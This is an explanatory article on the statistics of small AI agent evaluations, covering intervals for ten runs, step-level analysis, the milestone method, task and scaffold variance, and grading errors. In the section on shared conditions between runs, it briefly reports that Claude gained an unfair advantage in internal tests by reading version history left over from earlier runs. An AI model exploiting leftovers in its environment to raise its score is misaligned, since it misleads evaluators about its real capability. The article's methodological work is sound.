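Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when comparisons are strongly related, for example because the models attempted the same test items. Arawjo recommends other corrections for such data, but tested them on samples of 15 to 100 items and advises using one of the best-performing corrections only for samples of at least 30. The evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for models with ten runs each.

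It also uses *rank bands* to group models that the data can't separate, since numbering them from first to last would overstate what the data show. With so few runs, even bands can be hard to draw. If three models score 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, the first and last differ significantly when tested as a pair, but the middle one doesn't differ significantly from either. It fits equally well in a band with either one, so the data don't justify any particular placement.

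## What can ten runs say about the steps inside a task?

In a success rate, a run that fails immediately counts the same as one that fails one step from the end, so evaluators of long tasks often also report how far runs progressed. On the 32-step network simulation, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its ten runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Step counts add information, but ten runs of 32 steps provide far less of it than 320 separate tests would.

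### Three ways to count steps

Suppose an agent attempts an eight-step task ten times. It must complete the steps in order, and a run ends at the first step the agent fails. In this invented example, the runs complete 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8 steps.

| Step | Runs reaching it | Runs completing it | Share of all runs | Conditional step rate | Exact interval for the conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
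| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 70% | 78% | 40.0% to 97.2% |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 40% | 57% | 18.4% to 90.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 39.8% to 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 75% | 19.4% to 99.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 67% | 9.4% to 99.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% | 15.8% to 100% |

The *share of all runs* that complete a step always has a denominator of ten, so the Wilson and exact intervals for ten runs apply to it directly. This share never rises from one step to the next.

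The *conditional step rate* is the share of runs reaching a step that complete it. It better shows where the agent has trouble, but its denominator shrinks as runs drop out. Seven runs reached step 4 and four completed it, which gives an exact interval of 18% to 90%. Only two runs reached step 8, and although both completed it, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 16%.

The *average number of steps completed* is 41 divided by 10, or 4.1. The column of shares also adds up to 4.1, because each run adds a tenth to the share for every step it completes.

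Step 4 has the lowest conditional success rate, but the counts alone don't establish that it is harder than the others. Across all steps, the runs succeeded in 41 of 49 attempts, or 84%. If every step had that same rate, a step reached by seven runs, as step 4 was, would stop three or more of them about 9% of the time. The chance of seeing such a result in at least one of the eight steps is higher. The transcripts of the three runs that stopped at step 4 may show why they stopped.

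Conditional rates also describe a selected group of runs, those that passed every earlier step. Suppose half of an agent's runs begin with a good plan, which gives a 90% chance of passing each step, and half begin with a bad one, which gives 50%. The conditional rate at step 1 is 70%. By step 4 most of the bad-plan runs have failed, so the rate rises to 84% even though the steps are no easier.

When a benchmark stops at the first mistake, most of the data may come from the first step. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the right place to click in medical imaging software, in tasks of two or three steps. A wrong click ends the scoring of the task and invalidates every later step. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, got 5.1% of first steps right and 4.9% of steps overall, and completed no task. The overall figure is almost no evidence about the later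 steps, because the model hardly ever reached them. Shakeel and colleagues sensibly report first-step accuracy and task completion separately.

### Why the run is the unit

A run that fails at step 4 of 32 also fails steps 5 to 32. Those 28 failures follow from the first, so counting them as separate evidence would make the result look much more precise than it is.

Biologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to be sure. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing a researcher can independently assign to a treatment, and the observational unit as the thing the researcher measures. An evaluator starts each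 run independently and measures the steps within it, so the run is the experimental unit and the sample size is the number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, likewise treat one complete attempt as the basic observation.

Steps within a run are not worthless, though. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information about the average as the correlated ones do. For n runs of m steps each, it is:

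effective sample size = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the within-run correlation, which measures how similar the outcomes within a run are. Medical researchers use the same correction when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines ρ as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance, and for agents each run is a cluster.

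With ten runs of 32 steps and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 320/(1 + 31 × 0.3) = 320/10.3, or about 31. It would be 320 with no correlation and 10 with a correlation of 1, because every run would then pass all its steps or none.

The illustrative value of 0.3 is plausible. The spread of the ten runs in the invented table implies a correlation of about 0.31, so its 80 outcomes carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher. If an agent had to pass 32 steps in order, with a 97.6% chance at each, it would complete 22 on average. The within-run correlation would then be about 0.58, and the 320 outcomes would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones.

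Even these numbers apply only to the average over steps. For the rate of full completion, the sample size is still ten.

### An interval for the average

An evaluator can avoid estimating the correlation by counting the steps each run completed and analyzing only those ten counts. Student's t interval for ten counts is their mean plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the counts divided by √10.

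In the invented example, the standard deviation is 2.5 steps and the standard error is 0.8, so the t interval around the mean of 4.1 is 2.3 to 5.9. Treating the 80 outcomes as independent would give 3.2 to 5.0, about half the width. The t interval is only approximate with ten skewed values, and it would have zero width if every run stopped at the same step.

The AI Security Institute published Mythos Preview's average but not the ten step counts behind it. The published figures still limit the uncertainty. An average of 22 steps over ten runs means about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each.

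- If the seven had all stopped at about the same place, the t interval would run from about 17 to 27 steps. That is the narrowest it could be.
- If some of the seven had failed at the very first step and the rest at the very last, it would run from about 11 steps to the full 32.

Most of Mythos Preview's average lead of six steps over Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs that finished, because its unfinished runs averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The average number of steps and the success rate are therefore not independent evidence that Mythos Preview is better.

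An average doesn't determine a success rate either. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple model in which every step of a task carries the same risk of ending the attempt. A success rate of 97.6% per step matches the average of 22 steps but implies that 46% of runs finish. Matching the observed 30% requires a rate of 96.3% per step, which implies an average of only 18 steps. With only ten runs, this mismatch doesn't rule out the model, since 46% is well inside the Wilson interval for 3 successes out of 10. Another agent could have the same average and never finish, if one late step always stopped it.

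Averages also count every step equally, though one may be a routine scan and another the hardest part of the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots progress on the simulation as the proportion of the 32 steps completed. It rightly lists the whole simulation as one task, alongside benchmarks with up to 100 tasks.

### Medians and shaded bands

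Sorting the runs by number of steps gives an interval for the *median* without assuming any shape for the distribution. Half of all possible runs would take fewer steps than the median and half would take more, so each run has an even chance of falling on either side.

The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest of ten runs has about a 98% chance of containing the true median. The second-lowest run lies above the median only if at most one run falls below the median. This is as likely as getting at most one head in ten coin tosses, which has probability 11/1,024. The second-highest run lies below the median with the same probability, so the range misses the median with probability 22/1,024. In the invented example, the range is 2 to 8 steps, which is valid but too wide to be much use.

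The range from the lowest to the highest of ten runs contains the median about 99.8% of the time, but it is less reliable as a forecast of another run, which is how people usually read it. An eleventh run is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 11 chance of being the new lowest or highest, and it falls inside the old range about 82% of the time.

Both percentages assume that no values tie. Step counts often tie, which can only raise the percentages, provided the range includes its endpoints.

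The shaded bands on the AI Security Institute's charts span the lowest to the highest result, so a new run has at least an 82% chance of landing inside Mythos Preview's band at any one token budget. It is less likely to stay inside the band at every budget, because it could fall outside at any of them.

The bands on the chart aren't comparable because the number of runs varies. For the three older models whose runs drop from 15 to 5 at 10 million tokens, the chance that a new run falls inside the band falls from about 88% to 67% (again assuming no ties). The band can narrow there just because it contains fewer runs, which a reader could easily mistake for the agent becoming more consistent. The institute marks the change with a dashed line and gives the run counts in the caption.

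Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the interval for its median, which goes from the second-lowest value to the second-highest, extends to 32. These ten runs therefore don't rule out that the typical run finishes the whole simulation. The exact interval for 3 out of 10 supports the same conclusion because it extends above 50%.

### Multiplying step rates

If an agent never finishes a task, its success on individual steps might still show how close it is. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes estimating this with a *milestone method*. The method divides a task into ordered milestones and starts the agent several times at each one, from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are complete. Multiplying the success rates for the milestones gives an estimated success rate for the whole task.

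The prepared states are necessary because multiplying conditional rates from ordinary runs only reproduces the observed success rate. Each numerator cancels the next denominator. In the invented table, the product is 10/10 × 9/10 × 7/9 × 4/7 × 4/4 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/2 = 2/10.

When runs are started separately for each milestone, every milestone gets a full set of runs. Suppose a task has two halves and an agent passes each 5% of the time, so the true success rate for the whole task is 0.25%. In 100 full runs, only about five would reach the second half, and the estimated success rate would have a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, twice the rate itself. Running each half 100 times takes roughly the same resources and reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 points.

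Phuong and colleagues used ten runs per milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines their result for "Implement paper", a four-milestone task. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound on the probability of full success of less than 1 in 2,700, using a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on each milestone's success rate.

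That bound is very low for forty failures. The same prior gives an upper limit of 28.5% for any single milestone, and multiplying four such limits gives about 1 in 150. The reported bound is lower still because all four rates are unlikely to be at their limits together. Forty failures on the whole task would give an exact upper limit of 8.8%. The difference comes from assuming that success requires passing these four milestones and that the rates from prepared states can be multiplied.

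### Where the product goes wrong

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the milestone method reduces variance but found that it introduces bias, underestimating the true success rate for many realistic tasks.

The team built ten tasks with sequential subtasks, such as running Python code or solving logic problems, and ran each task and each milestone 100 times. When success required the agent to submit every intermediate answer in the right order, the product of the milestone success rates usually agreed well with the measured rate for full runs. When only the final answer mattered, the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks, because agents were reaching the answer by routes that skipped the milestones.

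How much this matters depends on the task. Someone setting up a Bitcoin wallet has little choice about the order of the steps, but someone fixing several bugs can start with any of them. For a dangerous capability, an underestimate is the worse error because the bound is supposed to be an upper limit.

The choice of starting state can also make the estimate too high or too low. On one of the ten tasks, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. The estimate was too low when the second milestone started from those solutions, but rose to 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution, compared with a true rate of about 1%.

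Even with a single route and faithful starting states, the product can underestimate the full-run success rate if something, such as the quality of the plan, persists through a run. The agent whose plan is good half the time passes each of four milestones 70% of the time when started afresh there, so the product is 24%. In full runs, a good plan lasts through all four milestones, and the agent succeeds 36% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove their bounds only under a condition that rules out such shared causes.

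Software benchmarks have since supplied large errors in the opposite direction. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, cite two:

- On SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on programming milestones attempted separately from clean copies of the code. The best score was 38% when they had to keep building on their own work.
- On ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began from a correct version of the code and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures in the main comparison were on bugs that the same systems had fixed from the clean version.

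These figures are averages over milestones and bugs. They don't measure the milestone method's error directly, because that would require comparing the product of the milestone success rates with the rate of full success. They do show that a prepared state can be much easier than the one an agent would create for itself, so an evaluator can't assume that the method underestimates full success and correct for that.

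Peng and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch with the *horizon residual*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success rates. If an agent passes each of four repairs 80% of the time from clean states, multiplying the four rates gives a predicted success rate of 41% for the whole task. If the agent completes the whole task only 10% of the time, the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A positive residual means that full runs succeed less often than the separate steps predict, but it does not identify the cause.

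Ten runs are too few for this. With m runs at each step and m₀ full runs, the approximate variance of the residual is:

sum over steps of (1 − q)/(m × q), plus (1 − P)/(m₀ × P)

where q is a step's success rate and P is the rate for the whole task. With ten runs of each kind, the four steps contribute 0.1 in total and the full runs contribute 0.9, for a standard deviation of 1. A rough 95% interval for the residual is then −0.55 to 3.37. The separate steps might overpredict success by a factor of 29 or underpredict it by a factor of 1.7. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the ten full runs, so extra runs of the individual steps would barely help.

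### How many attempts the agent gets

A bound on the chance of success in one attempt isn't very reassuring if the agent can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the four-milestone task might exceed 1%, given ten failures at each milestone.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty failures support up to 169 attempts at 97.5% confidence, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same forty failures support only 10. Most software agents can save their work, so the smaller number seems more relevant for them.

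Both numbers still depend on the agent doing no better in the states it reaches than in the prepared ones, and the forty runs didn't test that assumption.

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the older literature on estimating rare events by simulation. One technique from that literature, *multilevel splitting*, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it starts each stage from states that earlier simulations reached. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to rare behaviours of language models, using the models' internal activations to guide the search. The adapted method returned zero less often than the alternatives did, and its estimates were often more accurate.

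Splitting avoids human-written starting points, but it needs enough successful runs to supply the starting states instead. In the invented example, only four of the ten runs got past step 4. The estimates for later steps would all depend on those four states, however many times the evaluator restarted the agent from them.

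## What uncertainty does a binomial interval leave out?

Wilson's interval for 3 successes in 10 runs, 11% to 60%, covers only the chance variation between runs of one agent on one task with one set-up. It assumes that the runs are independent and the grading is correct. It doesn't account for how performance would change on a different task, with different software, or after the developer updates the model. The exact interval has the same limitations.

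### When runs succeed or fail together

Runs stop being independent when something outside the agent affects several of them at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as examples. If five runs fail because the test machine ran out of memory, the failures have one cause and are weak evidence about the agent. Shared conditions can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier runs.

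Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on days when the servers are fast and 10% on days when they are slow, and half of all days are slow. Its success rate over many days is 30%. The Wilson interval contains 30% when the score is between 1 and 5 out of 10. An evaluator who does all ten runs on one day gets such a score 62% of the time if the day is fast and 65% if it is slow. Coverage is therefore about 64%, compared with 92% for independent runs. By the effective-sample-size formula in the previous section, the ten runs give about as much information as four runs on separate days.

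The ten results can't reveal this problem, because ten runs on a slow day look just like ten runs of a worse agent. Doing each run on a different day would restore the 92%, as long as slow days don't come in streaks.

Evaluators can also remove some shared causes. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has new limits on time, processing power and memory. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

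If all ten runs share a prompt or starting state, the interval can still be valid for that prompt or state, but it doesn't cover how much the success rate would change with another one.

### Ten tasks with ten runs each

The same is true of tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each of ten tasks. The agent solves five tasks every time and never solves the other five. Pooling the runs gives 50 successes in 100, for which the Wilson interval is 40.4% to 59.6%.

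The pooled interval is too wide for the agent's average success rate on these ten tasks. It treats the runs as 100 coin tosses, but the agent solved the same five tasks in every round. Some uncertainty remains, because an agent can score 10 out of 10 on a task with a true rate below 100%. The five solved tasks had 50 successes in 50 runs, which gives an exact interval of 92.9% to 100%. The five unsolved tasks had 50 failures in 50 runs, which gives 0% to 7.1%. The average over all ten tasks is therefore roughly between 46% and 54%.

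The interval of 40.4% to 59.6% is too narrow for the agent's success rate on similar tasks. All ten runs of each task gave the same result, so the evaluator effectively has ten observations, one per task. Five successes in ten give an interval of 23.7% to 76.3%.

| Interval | 10 runs per task | 100 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| All runs pooled | 40.4% to 59.6% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| Average on these ten tasks | About 46% to 54% | About 49.6% to 50.4% |
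| Average on similar tasks | 23.7% to 76.3% | 23.7% to 76.3% |

The right-hand column assumes that the pattern continues over ten times as many runs. The pooled interval becomes much narrower, but the evaluator learns nothing from the extra runs about how the agent would do on an eleventh task.

A little algebra shows why pooling goes wrong in both directions. Let T be the number of tasks and m the number of runs of each. Let B be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task. The variance of the average score is then:

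Pooled binomial formula: (B + W)/(T × m)

These tasks: W/(T × m)

Similar tasks: B/T + W/(T × m)

The three agree only if B is zero, meaning every task has the same true success rate. In the example, B is 0.25 and W is zero or close to it. Running each task more times reduces only the terms divided by m, so B/T shrinks only if the evaluator adds tasks.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

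Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of test items, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating both, using simulations and the results of 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks.

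A common method divides the standard deviation of the results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows that this gives intervals for benchmark accuracy that are much wider than necessary. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, and asking each question several times makes the interval narrower. A hierarchical model, described in a later section, narrowed it further but required more assumptions. Because intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on similar ones.

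A group of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic questions. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. An evaluator who wanted to know how models handle such tables in general would learn more from new questions than from repeating the same ones.

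Agents show the same pattern. In the 60,000 software-repair runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of 500 tasks with one scaffold. If every attempt had a 63.5% chance of success, the model's score on the 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points from one round to the next. The measured standard deviation was 1.1 points, because the agent succeeded almost always or almost never on many of the tasks.

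Even with that smaller variation, the best and worst of ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points for each of the 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. A new model that beats an old one by 3 points in a single round may therefore be no better, even on those same 500 tasks.

### How much the choice of tasks adds

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports results much like the invented example. Four language models played number-choosing games in which the right move depends on how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. Each model played each combination of game, opponent and available information 20 times. In one game, when told how its opponent reasoned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right move 49% of the time. It was mostly right against simple opponents but reasoned one step too few against more sophisticated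 ones.

Zhang and Sarkar calculated Wilson intervals for each model's accuracy, then used a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of repeated games instead of single games. The bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider. If all 20 games in each group had ended the same way, they would have been about √20, or 4.5, times wider, so the repeats must have added very little information. Pooling the four models put up to 80 games in each group, and the bootstrap interval was then 7.6 times wider than the Wilson interval.

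Zhang and Sarkar conclude that intervals calculated as if the games were independent are too narrow. They are right for claims about similar games and opponents. For accuracy on the exact combinations they tested, the algebra above suggests that Wilson's intervals are more likely to be too wide.

Agent tasks are usually less extreme. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring the reliability of a single run by the *intraclass correlation*, here the share of the variance that lies between tasks. For voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) puts this share at 27% to 31% for task completion, depending on the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers 642 programming tasks, attributes 32% of the variance in outcomes to the task.

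If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, ten tasks with ten runs each carry about as much information as 27 independent runs. A score of 50% then has a Wilson interval of 32% to 68%. Anglin, who studied several texts by the same person, found that grouped data require adjusting the multiplier for the small number of groups as well as adjusting the sample size. With ten tasks, the multiplier is 2.26, from Student's t distribution, instead of 1.96, and the interval widens to about 30% to 70%.

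All these intervals for success rates on similar tasks assume that the evaluator drew the tasks at random from a larger collection. People usually pick tasks that are interesting, affordable and easy to grade, and no formula corrects for that. The AI Security Institute's 32-step network simulation is a single task, so even 1,000 runs of it would give no estimate of how much the success rate varies between networks.

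### Different software, settings and budgets

In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 while keeping the same scaffold cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Both gaps are far too large to be run-to-run noise.

Smaller changes to a scaffold can also affect success rates. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold, or harness. The first gave the model the full conversation. The second shortened older tool results as the model's working space filled up, and intervened when work stalled or repeated itself. On 169 software tasks with little working space, the model produced 43 complete solutions with the first version and 72 with the second.

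Other comparisons found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap had an interval that excluded zero. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried three scaffolds with four models, and none gave any model a higher success rate than a baseline scaffold did. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explains only 0.3% of the variance in outcomes.

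Part of the explanation is that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds tied to particular model families. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its family's scaffold than with the general-purpose one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower with its own. Some of the largest gaps may be partly due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites differences of up to 27.4 points between scaffolds on one model, but notes that such figures come mostly from single, unrepeated runs.

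A small average effect can also hide larger changes on individual tasks. *From Evidence to Action* compared two scaffolds for a Qwen model on 570 cases, counting a case as a success if at least two of three runs succeeded. The outcomes differed on 134 cases. One scaffold succeeded on 75 of these and the other on the remaining 59, so their average success rates were less than 3 points apart. Some of the 134 differences must be due to chance, since each case had only three runs. Still, an evaluator with a single task can't assume that a new scaffold leaves the success rate on that task unchanged just because the benchmark average barely changes.

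The effect of a larger budget depends on the rest of the set-up. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked coding agents to solve four scientific tasks using published specialist models. They tried 432 configurations per task, five times each, varying the information, time limit and underlying model, among other things. With more time, agents built on the two smaller models finished more often but scored lower on average in the runs they finished. Agents built on the largest model improved on both measures. A ranking of models at one time limit might therefore not hold at another.

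Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. The other 46% came from differences between configurations, which an interval for a single configuration leaves out.

### A different model under the same name

A model can change while its name stays the same. The AI Security Institute said that its scores of 3 and 6 out of 10 for Mythos Preview came from different checkpoints. Someone who saw only the name might pool the scores into 9 out of 20, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 66%. That interval would estimate the average success rate of the two checkpoints rather than the rate of either one.

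The company running the model can also change. Zhang and Sarkar accessed their models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models. They allowed it to switch hosts, so consecutive requests could go to different companies. A host could also ignore or cap settings such as temperature. Zhang and Sarkar recorded the host for every turn and advise using a single host to reproduce a run exactly.

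Ten runs before an update and ten after would usually fail to detect even a drop in the true success rate from 60% to 30%. The scaffold is even more likely to change between tests, since popular coding scaffolds ship more than two releases a day, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Recording the date, checkpoint, host and scaffold version takes almost no effort and lets readers check whether the results in two cells came from the same agent.

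### Errors in grading

A binomial interval applies to the rate at which runs pass the grader, which may differ from the rate at which the agent completes the task. Suppose an agent completes the task 60% of the time, but the grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The expected share of runs that pass is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%.

With ten runs, this error is small compared with the width of the interval. A score of 5 out of 10 gives an interval of 24% to 76%, which includes the true rate of 60%. More runs narrow the interval around the wrong rate, so 500 passes in 1,000 runs give 46.9% to 53.1%, which excludes the true rate.

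An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation to get the true success rate, (0.50 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 60%. But those rates must be estimated by checking a sample of runs by hand, which adds more uncertainty. Arawjo considers it especially dangerous to run statistical tests on uncorrected scores from a language model judge, and provides tests that correct for the judge's bias.

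Grading problems can be far larger than in this example. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected an answer of 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, grading doesn't explain the whole 53-point gap. Even so, the interval for 4 successes in 10 runs, a rate close to the original score, extends only to 69%, well below 95%.

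Grading errors don't necessarily cancel out when two models are compared. In some tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

Grading errors also matter for scores of 0 out of 10. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task and checking that it passes the grader. Without that check, the upper limit of 27.8% for ten failures may describe a task that no agent could pass.

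## When should a result be stated in words instead of as a rate?

A score of 3 out of 10 has an exact interval of 7% to 65%, which does not include the added uncertainty from shared servers, grading errors or a changed checkpoint. Readers may learn less from a percentage this uncertain than from a plain account of what happened in the ten runs. Some organisations use a fixed rule about sample size or interval width to decide when to withhold a percentage.

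### Fixed rules, applied to ten runs

The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 observations, meaning test items rather than repeated runs of one task. Arawjo wanted a minimum below which the software makes no guarantees, and chose 15 partly because false positives were hardest to control there without losing power. Intervals don't change abruptly at 15. For a model that succeeds about half the time, going from ten runs to 15 narrows the Wilson interval only from 53 percentage points to 45.

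The US National Center for Health Statistics, which publishes federal health data, has stricter rules. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell its staff to suppress a percentage, meaning leave it out of the publication, in any of these cases:

- The sample has fewer than 30 observations.
- The exact 95% interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
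- The interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, and its width is more than 130% of the percentage itself.

Ten runs fail both rules whatever the score. With 0 or 10 successes they only just fail the second, because the exact interval is then at its narrowest, 30.8 points wide. An evaluator who followed these standards would not publish a success rate from ten runs.

Pooling tasks may not help, because the minimum of 30 also applies to the effective sample size, which was only about 27 in the earlier example of ten tasks with ten runs each.

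With exactly 30 runs, an evaluator can publish the success rate for a model that succeeds 25 times, which has an interval 29 points wide. The interval for 5 successes is equally wide, but that is 174% of the 17% success rate, so the rate can't be published. The evaluator could still publish the same data as an 83% failure rate. Apart from scores of 0 and 30, which have special rules, a table of success rates would therefore show only models that succeeded at least 25 times. Parker and colleagues partly address this problem by letting staff publish the larger of the two percentages with a footnote about the smaller one.

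### The case for always printing the count

The opposing view is that evaluators should always print the number of successes, the number of runs and the interval. Readers learn more from a wide interval than from a blank cell, because they can see how uncertain the success rate is. Someone who later does another ten runs under the same conditions can also add them to a published result such as 3 out of 10, which would be impossible if the table had only an asterisk.

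The reasons for the health rules also apply only partly to agents. Parker and colleagues explain that many of the center's reports have no room for intervals, so staff need an automatic way to keep unreliable percentages out. In shorter reports, analysts may publish an estimate that fails the standards if they justify it and mark it as unreliable. Another reason is patient privacy, which is not a concern for agent runs on a simulated network. The Oregon Health Authority's *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2025) give privacy as a reason for suppressing data, and otherwise favour sharing as much as possible.

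Still, an interval is enough only if readers see it. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Even when a paper prints an interval, a news story or a slide may repeat only the percentage, which doesn't show whether it came from 10 runs or 10,000.

The results table should always include the count and the interval, since it has room for them and other researchers need them. Abstracts, headlines and charts without error bars should not give a bare percentage from ten runs. "Completed 3 of 10 runs" is just as short and includes the sample size.

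A fixed limit on interval width is a poor guide to which conclusions the text may draw. A score of 9 out of 10 has an exact interval 44 points wide, which fails the health standards, but the result is enough to conclude that the agent succeeds more often than it fails. A score of 27 out of 30 passes the standards, but its interval of 73% to 98% doesn't settle whether the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

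### A test based on the decision

The health agency itself treats its standards as one possible guide. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates* tells analysts to judge whether an estimate is reliable enough for their own research objective. For agents, two questions cover most objectives:

1. Does the whole interval lie on one side of the success rate that matters for the decision?
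2. Is the gap between two models larger than ten runs each could plausibly produce by chance?

If both answers are no, the data support only a *qualitative reading*, which is a report of what happened and how, without a claim about the size or ranking of success rates.

The first question needs a threshold, which might come from a safety policy that applies above a 10% success rate or from a company that will use an agent only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. The table shows which scores out of ten are enough to conclude that the success rate is above or below the threshold. It uses exact intervals because someone will act on the result.

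| Threshold | Scores that put the true rate above it | Scores that put it below | Scores that leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 to 10 | None | 0 to 3 |
| 25% | 6 to 10 | None | 0 to 5 |
| 50% | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 75% | None | 0 to 4 | 5 to 10 |
| 90% | None | 0 to 6 | 7 to 10 |

Several entries are "None", and an evaluator can find this out before doing any runs. No result from ten runs can show that a model's success rate at a dangerous task is below 10%, or that an agent is dependable enough to meet a 90% requirement.

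Even when a clear answer is possible, ten runs may be unlikely to give one. An agent with a true rate of 30% is well above a 10% threshold, but it gets the 4 or more successes needed to show this in only 35% of ten-run cells. The same agent is well below a 50% threshold, but it gets the 0 or 1 successes needed to show that in only 15%.

The earlier table of detectable gaps answers the second question for two models, and comparing more than two requires a larger gap.

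Evaluators have to choose the threshold before they see the results, because after a score of 4 out of 10, anyone can find a threshold that the interval clears. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends starting with the purpose of an evaluation and defining precisely what it measures, because this limits what anyone can claim from the results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. Its two examples of a purpose, assessing the risk of cyber misuse and comparing models, match the two questions above.

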